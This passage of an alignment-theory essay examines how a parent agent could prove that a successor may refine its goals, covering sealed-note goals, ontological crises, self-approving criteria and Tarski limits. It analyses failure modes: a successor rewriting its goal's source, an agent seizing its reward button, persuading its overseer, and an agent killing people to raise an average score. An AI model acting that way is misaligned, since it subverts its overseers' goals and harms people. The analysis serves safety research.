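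Learning does not close the gap between u and u′ either, since the extension keeps a single utility function throughout. With practice, a later self that maximizes u′ gets better at achieving u′. On Tuesday it will leave the registers alone more reliably, which raises the Monday self's incentive to solder the wire from $19.80 towards $20. In the extension, utility runs from 0 to 1, and the allowance for error in Knowledge of Decision Procedure would be close to 1 or above it, so the theorem would still be true but would rule out almost nothing.

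The extension's results also depend on the earlier and later selves using the same estimates. The extension does not settle what happens when a successor learns separately and forms its own estimates. Even two agents with the same u would then need some way to compare their judgements.

Other work on probabilistic tiling is at an early stage. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* lists conditions under which an expected-utility maximizer would tile in any environment, and notes that a logical inductor, an idealized reasoner that gradually learns logical facts, meets some of them in the limit. It warns that the proof may have serious problems. In notes for a follow-up to *Understanding Trust*, abramdemski (2025) describes Scott Garrabrant's idea of letting UDT agents communicate with each other. The first informal proof was wrong, and several drafts followed.

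Communication could plausibly help with the two buttons. If an agent left its other self a note reading "I pressed green", the other self would have a good reason to press green too, because both want the $10. A note would not help with the registers if the Tuesday self maximized u′, because the Tuesday self would learn what the Monday self wanted but have no reason to do it.

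## Writing goal refinement into the criterion of action

So far, the parent has known its goal exactly and has compared each new goal with it. But an agent may build a successor partly because it does not fully know what it wants. *Embedded Agency* calls the problem of getting a more capable successor to pursue its maker's goals reliably *robust delegation*. This is hard partly because an agent that cannot state its goal exactly will struggle to guarantee that its successor serves that goal. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's own difficulty to that of helping a toddler, who may want things that make no sense and who seems to want almost anything if you ask in the right way.

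Such a parent would like to permit *goal refinement*, a change that makes its goal more specific or better informed without allowing outcomes the original goal rules out. The entailment premise allows this for one known successor at a time. A more ambitious idea is to write the permission into the criterion of action, so that later agents can refine their goals in ways the founder never considered.

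This section describes four designs for writing goal refinement into the criterion of action. Two are based on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's discussion of agents with sensors and a self-approving criterion. The applications to changing goals and the register examples are extensions of their work. Unless otherwise stated, the parent uses T₁ and the successor uses T₀.

### A goal in a sealed note

Suppose the founder does not know which numbers belong in the registers, but someone who does has written them on a note and sealed it. The founder's goal is for the registers to hold whatever the note says:

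G: ∃x ∃y [N(x, y) ∧ R(x, y)]

Here ∃x means "there is a number x", N(x, y) means that the note contains "x, y", and R(x, y) means that the first register holds x and the second holds y. The successor, which can open the note, reads "2, 6" and adopts R(2, 6) as its goal.

The parent has not read the note, so it cannot prove that R(2, 6) implies G. For all it knows, the note contains "5, 1". But it can prove, for every x and y, that if the note contains "x, y" and the registers hold x and y, then G is true. The entailment premise therefore holds for whatever pair the successor finds, provided the successor reads the note correctly.

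Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their proof to successors that have sensors and can act on information their parents lack. The argument has four steps when applied to the note. Let S(x, y) mean that the successor's camera reports "x, y".

(1) build → ∀b [b → ∃x ∃y (S(x, y) ∧ □(b → (∅ ∨ R(x, y))))]

The successor is designed to act only after the camera has reported a pair, and only if it has proved that its action leads to ∅ or puts that pair in the registers.

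(2) ∀x ∀y [S(x, y) → N(x, y)]

The camera reports only what the note says.

(3) ∀b ∀x ∀y [□(b → (∅ ∨ R(x, y))) → (b → (∅ ∨ R(x, y)))]

These are instances of the soundness schema for T₀.

(4) build → ∀b [b → (∅ ∨ G)]

Lines 1 and 3 imply that anything the successor does either leads to ∅ or puts the reported pair in the registers. The reported pair is the one in the note, by line 2, so the result is ∅ or G. The parent deals with an idle successor as before, and it can build.

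The central step is a lemma about trust, which also covers other kinds of evidence. Let e be a sentence that records an observation:

If the successor observes e, and □(e → (b → (∅ ∨ G))), then b → (∅ ∨ G).

The soundness schema removes the box, which leaves "if e, then b leads to ∅ or G", and e holds because the sensors are reliable. So the parent has to trust the successor's evidence as well as its reasoning. It has to know what form the evidence will take, but not what the evidence will be. "Whatever the camera reports is true" is easy to state when every report has the form "the note says x, y", and much harder when a report could be any sentence.

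### Misread and unread notes

Line 2 is a claim about a camera, so logic can't establish it and the designers have to supply it as an axiom. If a smudge makes the camera report "2, 8", the successor will write 2 and 8, with a valid proof, and lose $1,000. Suppose the camera makes such a mistake once in a thousand notes and the successor otherwise succeeds. Building the successor then gains $18.98 on average, so a parent that compared expected utilities would build it, but a parent with a goal predicate would have to refuse unless its designers had given it the axiom that the camera never errs.

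The mistake is worse if the successor replaces its goal with the pair it has read. Once its goal is R(2, 8), rereading the note doesn't help, because writing 2 and 6 would now fail. A successor that kept the original goal and treated the camera's report as evidence could correct itself if it had not yet acted. In the safer form of this design, the successor therefore keeps its goal and changes only its beliefs about it.

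Yudkowsky has terms for goals of this kind. *Meta-utility function* defines a meta-utility function as one that combines several simple utility functions into a larger structure, for example to describe an agent that learns the "correct" utility function from data. The *ideal target* is the function the agent would arrive at with all the accessible evidence. In the example from *Ideal target*, chocolate is worth €8 if the sky is blue and €5 if it is not. Since the sky is blue, chocolate is worth €8 in the ideal target, even if the agent has never looked up. In the same way, R(2, 6) is the target of the founder's goal before anyone opens the note.

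An agent may never learn which utility function it has. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Moral uncertainty* describes a coin tossed inside a sealed box, which explosives then destroy. The agent's utility function is U₁ if the coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave as though its utility function were 0.5 · U₁ + 0.5 · U₂.

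If someone burned the founder's note unread, and it was equally likely to have said "2, 6" or "6, 2", then writing 2 and 6 would lose $490 on average (half of $20 minus half of $1,000). Under either kind of criterion, the agent should leave the registers alone.

### A successor with a pen

A different failure occurs if the successor can write on the note. The founder's goal is for the registers to match the note, but it does not specify when the note is to be read. The successor could cross out "2, 6", write "4, 4", and put 4 in both registers. It could prove that this satisfies G, and the founder's criterion would allow it.

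*Embedded Agency* gives a general version of this worry: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." Its main example is an agent that learns from a reward button. The programmers press the button when they like what the agent has done, but the agent would get more reward by seizing the button. Even if the programmers move the button inside the agent, in a box that punishes tampering, an agent that understands the situation will still want control of the box.

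Changing how the agent uses the box does help. The agent can run the expected outcomes of its plans through the box as it is now, instead of trying to get a high output from it in the future. The present box then gives a low score to the plan to tamper with it. Daniel Dewey calls agents of this kind observation-utility maximizers. The corresponding repair for the registers is to put a date in the goal, so that it refers to the pair the note held when it was sealed, whatever the successor later writes on the note.

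Dating the goal works less well when the information is in people's heads. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that correctly locates value in human preferences might still hand out the drug, because the resulting preferences are easy to satisfy. Tying the goal to people's preferences as of last Tuesday would remove this incentive, but it would also commit the agent to those preferences.

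There is also no note for human values. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, wrote that nobody knew a simple meta-utility function that would turn observations of humans into their true values, or even into a good target for an AI with a limited task. He allowed that a short program could in principle do this, even though the values are complicated. The sealed note shows how a parent could approve a successor that used such a program, but not how to write the program.

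### When the description loses its terms

The founder's description mentions a note and two registers. A successor that understands the world better might have a model that contains neither the note nor the registers.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states in its model of the world. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. A parent in this position cannot begin to prove the entailment premise, because its goal and its successor's are expressed in different vocabularies.

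De Blanc solves this by translating the utility function U from the old states to the new ones. He constructs a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map in the other direction. He chooses the two maps to make each model's predictions of the other's movements and sensor readings as accurate as possible. The agent values a new state at the average of U over the distribution that φ assigns to it.

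De Blanc tried this on a small example. An agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns the corridor has five squares. His program matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to every other square, which is what most people would expect.

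But suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third square. Under the same map, the new fourth square has a utility of 1 and the new middle square has a utility of 0.496. The original goal was either true or false of each outcome, but the new one can be partly satisfied, and the criterion of action doesn't allow for an outcome that half satisfies G. The designers would need to add a cut-off, which would determine whether the middle square counted.

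The result can also depend on where the search starts. De Blanc's program started from random points and found several different local optima, and he reports the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large ontologies.

He suggests one could apply it by translating the utility function into a family of ontologies before switching the agent on. The translation procedure would then be part of the fixed description, and the parent could try to prove things about it.

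Demski and Garrabrant worry less about some of these crises. They think that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so our values can survive a radical change in our knowledge of physics. This seems right for the registers, since an engineer who learns something new about electrons still knows what it means for a register to hold 6. Demski and Garrabrant also want to know what happens when the high-level model itself changes radically, which is where a translation such as de Blanc's would be needed.

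### "The successor achieves its own goal"

The sealed note requires the founder to describe in advance what its successors should find out. The simplest way to avoid this is to drop the comparison between goals. Let Gₛ be whatever goal the successor has, and let the parent build it if T₁ proves

build → (∅ ∨ Gₛ)

This allows any refinement, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

The formula also allows a successor with any of the other register goals, provided that its theory is sound, because it is line 6′ of the earlier proof, which the parent derived for all six goals. A successor that wants both registers to hold 4 passes as easily as one that wants them to hold 2 and 6.

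Even soundness is unnecessary if the goal is easy enough. If Gₛ is "0 = 0", the parent can prove the formula without examining the successor, because 0 = 0 holds in every outcome. The successor could use an inconsistent theory and write whatever its suggester proposed. This is the proof-based equivalent of the hedonistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues.

Under this design, the parent's goal restricts only what the parent does directly, so the parent may build a machine whose goal is to write 4 and 4 even though it may not write them itself. To prevent this, the designers would have to specify which goals a successor may have. They could use the entailment premise, which brings back the original criterion, or look for another test.

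### "Good, or provably good by this same standard"

A parent might want to delegate the test as well. If it trusts its own standard, it could accept an action that meets the standard directly, and also one that provably meets the standard, without insisting on a direct argument about the registers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider a self-approving criterion of this kind and reject it. In the notation used here, an action a passes if T proves ψ(a), where

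ψ(a) ↔ [(a → (∅ ∨ G)) ∨ □ψ(a)]

In this formula, □ refers to proofs in T itself. The definition is circular, but the Gödel technique that produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem also produces a formula ψ that satisfies it.

Now let a be the action of writing 3 and 5.

1. By the definition, □ψ(a) is enough for ψ(a). So T proves □ψ(a) → ψ(a).
2. By Löb's theorem, T proves ψ(a).
3. The action passes.

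Nothing in these steps depends on the numbers, so every action passes, whatever G is.

Everything T has proved here is true. Writing 3 and 5 meets the standard "good, or provably good by this same standard" because T has a proof that it does. Unlike a theory that contains its own soundness schema, T may be sound, and the fault is in what the designers asked it to prove.

A stronger parent would not help. If □ refers to proofs in T₀, then the same three steps work in T₀, and a parent that uses T₁ can check that they do.

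Replacing "or" with "and" makes the criterion safe but pointless. Suppose instead that

ψ(a) ↔ [(a → (∅ ∨ G)) ∧ □ψ(a)]

If T proves ψ(a), it also proves that a leads to ∅ or G. Conversely, if T proves that a leads to ∅ or G, it has proved the first half of the definition, so it also proves □ψ(a) → ψ(a). By Löb's theorem, T then proves ψ(a). Adding self-approval to the original criterion therefore doesn't change which actions pass.

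The loop is what makes the "or" version fail. If the second half of that version required a proof that a leads to ∅ or G, instead of a proof of ψ(a), a sound theory would still reject 3 and 5. But the parent's standard would then differ from the one inside the box, and the parent's own parent would need yet another standard. Repeating this produces numbered layers like Weaver's.

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that makes a bad choice because of a similar loop. The agent can take $5 or $10. It first searches for proofs about what each choice would get it, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. The problem comes from the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If this sentence is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true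 because the agent does not take the $10. So the agent's theory can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is provable, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

An outsider could exploit a standard that approves itself. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) considers a policy for deciding which claims to endorse. If the policy accepts a claim because endorsing it would make it true, someone can construct a claim that qualifies, such as a dangerous permission that counts as authorized only because the policy has accepted it.

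Changing the logic might break the loop. Ahrenbach proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle while keeping a defensible picture of a rational agent. In a logic without Löb's theorem, the three-step argument above would fail. But the second half of the "or" version would still contain no condition on the registers, so the designers would need another reason to think an action approved through it was safe.

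### A fixed rule for changing goals

The remaining design accepts that goals may change and tries to control how. Let L(⌜G⌝, ⌜G′⌝) mean that a fixed rule permits an agent with goal G to build one with goal G′. The corner marks show that the rule applies to the goals as quoted sentences. The parent may build the successor if T₁ proves

build → [L(⌜G⌝, ⌜G′⌝) ∧ (∅ ∨ G′)]

In words: the change is one the rule allows, and the successor will achieve its new goal or do nothing.

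The safety of this design depends entirely on which goal changes the rule permits. If the rule permits a change only when the parent can prove the entailment premise, the design is the original criterion in a different form. Any looser rule allows goals that the entailment premise would exclude.

For example, a cautious designer might allow only small changes to the goal. Suppose every goal must have the form "the registers add up to m and multiply to n", and each generation may change either m or n by 1.

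| Agent | Goal | Whole numbers that satisfy it | Result of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Sum 8, product 12 | 2 and 6 | Gains $20 |
| Agent 1 | Sum 8, product 13 | None | Cannot succeed |
| Agent 2 | Sum 8, product 14 | None | Cannot succeed |
| Agent 3 | Sum 8, product 15 | 3 and 5 | Loses $1,000 |
| Agent 4 | Sum 8, product 16 | 4 and 4 | Loses $1,000 |

Every parent in this chain has a valid proof. The founder can prove in advance that all its descendants will obey the rule. But it cannot prove that they will leave the registers in a state it would accept, because the rule does not require that. The chain of updates that Moser and colleagues constructed drifts similarly, although no agent in it changes its goal.

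Real proposals have more sensible rules. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) describes an agent that maximizes one utility function, u, until a certain event and another, v, afterwards. It gains nothing by blocking the switch or bringing it about, at least for the kinds of update that its designers have programmed it to accept. This is useful if the designers might need to correct a mistake in u. Demski and colleagues describe that kind of openness to correction as a case of trust, in which the AI trusts the humans and would not interfere with them. But an agent's indifference to the switch does not make the outcomes of v good by the standard of u. If v permits 4 and 4, the agent will write them after the switch.

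The rule could require human approval. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, raises the question of whether a revised system keeps its authorized goals, or changes them only with human authorization, instead of redefining success for itself. It also says that if the part of the system that selects successors has changed, earlier guarantees need to be checked again. For the registers, the rule might require the owner to sign each new goal. A proof could then establish that the owner had signed, but not that the owner had noticed that "the registers add up to 8" allows 4 and 4, or that nobody had talked the owner into signing.

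The possibility of persuasion is hard to remove by rewording the rule. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models people whose reward functions can change and an AI that can influence the change, so the same event may score well by a person's earlier function and badly by the later one. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment for this setting, all of which may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical.

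Small details of a rule can matter a lot. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* discusses an agent that relearns human values as they evolve and updates its list of whose values count. One suggestion is that the people on the list at each step choose the next list by consensus. The designers must also decide how to count people who die. If the dead keep their last score, or count as 0, the agent may struggle to raise the total by any action. If the dead are left out of the calculation, the agent may have a reason to kill people.

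Suppose the agent averages people's scores, and three people have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 (invented figures). The average is 0.6. If the third person dies and drops out, the average rises to 0.85, so an agent that arranged the death would have fully complied with its rule.

### Quoted goals and Tarski's theorem

There is also a logical limit on this design. A parent that is considering one particular successor can simply use the successor's goal in its proof, as the formula above does with G′. But a founder that wants to cover every later generation does not know what their goals will be. It needs a general statement, such as:

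For every goal g that the rule permits, if an agent with goal g acts, then either ∅ results or g is true.

Here g stands for a quoted sentence, and the statement has to express that this sentence is true. To write such a statement, the founder needs a truth predicate, a formula True(x) that holds of a sentence's code number exactly when the sentence is true.

Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists for a whole language of the relevant strength. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states the theorem for arithmetic: no formula in the language of arithmetic defines truth for all the sentences of that language. The proof is short. Suppose that True(x) were such a formula. Gödel's technique supplies a sentence λ that is equivalent to "λ is not true":

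λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝)

where ¬ means "not". If λ is true, then True(⌜λ⌝) holds, so λ is false. If λ is false, then True(⌜λ⌝) does not hold, so λ is true. Both are impossible, so the formula cannot exist.

Provability does not have this problem, because arithmetic can define "g has a proof" for every sentence g. The soundness schema needs no truth predicate because it is an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula, and each axiom uses its formula directly instead of quoting it.

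The founder can have a truth predicate if the permitted goals are restricted. If every permitted goal has the form "the registers add up to m and multiply to n", then "the goal with numbers m and n is true" just means that the registers add up to m and multiply to n. The chain that drifted from 2 and 6 to 4 and 4 used goals of this form, so its founder could state the general claim. Arithmetic can also define truth for all sentences with at most a fixed number of switches between "for all" and "there is", so the designers can permit fairly complicated goals if they limit the number of switches.

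Another option is to define truth in a model. Set theory can describe a mathematical structure that represents the two registers and their possible contents, and can define which sentences are true *in that structure*. The founder could then quantify over every goal the structure's language can express. But the founder would still need a reason to think the structure matched the actual registers, and a successor with a new ontology might want to replace the structure.

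Neither option covers every goal that the agents could formulate. A rule that admitted any sentence the founder could express, including sentences about the truth of goals, would have to deal with a successor whose goal is achieved exactly when it fails. Demski and colleagues point to a framework for probabilistic self-reference by Paul Christiano and others that handles some such reasoning without contradiction, but it isn't computationally feasible.

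The agents also don't need the general statement if each parent checks only its own successor's goal, as in the earlier induction, but then the founder has no single theorem about all its descendants.

### Is a fixed higher-level goal enough?

The sealed note design works best. It works because the founder's goal stays fixed and only the successor's knowledge changes. People disagree about whether anyone should want more flexibility than this.

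A commenter on the LessWrong post *a theory of human values* thinks that at some point one has to hand control to a reflection procedure specified in advance. On this view, a person who seems to have changed their values for the better has really either learned something about what they wanted all along or followed a way of thinking they already accepted. A founder can refer to that way of thinking in its goal, just as it can refer to a note.

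The structure of the proofs partly supports this view. Demski and colleagues observe that a tiling argument fails unless every property it relies on persists. So if a chain of agents may change their goals under a rule, they must keep that rule. If they may also change the rule, they need another rule for doing so, and the last rule acts as the fixed goal.

Others think this leaves out something important. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that human values are malleable and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in them nor prevent legitimate ones. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* develops the same claim over several posts. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warns that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve "our old values". An agent with a perfectly stable goal could cause this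 outcome.

*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* goes further and considers AI systems whose aims change fundamentally during their lifetimes. It proposes that designers create a "meta-function" that guides the aims towards an equilibrium in line with human values, instead of trying to specify the aims themselves. But the designers would still have to choose the meta-function in advance, so it would be fixed instead of the aims.

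The disagreement is partly about how much a founder can foresee. Suppose the owner of the registers now wants 2 and 6 but will later want 3 and 5, and will change the prize to match. If the founder's goal is "the registers hold 2 and 6", the entailment premise rules out any successor that would follow the owner's new wishes. If the goal is "the registers hold the pair that the owner wants on the day of the prize", the founder can approve a successor that asks the owner which pair that is. A defender of the fixed goal can fairly reply that the founder in the first case just had the wrong goal.

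That reply is weaker if the owner also comes to reject the method. The owner might decide that the choice should never have belonged to one person and that everyone who uses the registers should vote on it. A founder whose goal refers to the owner's wishes could accommodate this only if those wishes included the vote. If the owner died before explaining the change, the successor would have to keep looking for the pair the owner wanted, whatever the other users said.

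A proof relies on a standard that is in place when the parent writes it, so it can't certify a change that the standard rejects, even though the change may still be right. The proof would fail at the same step, the entailment premise, whether the successor had lost its goal through a fault or had rightly concluded that the goal was too narrow.
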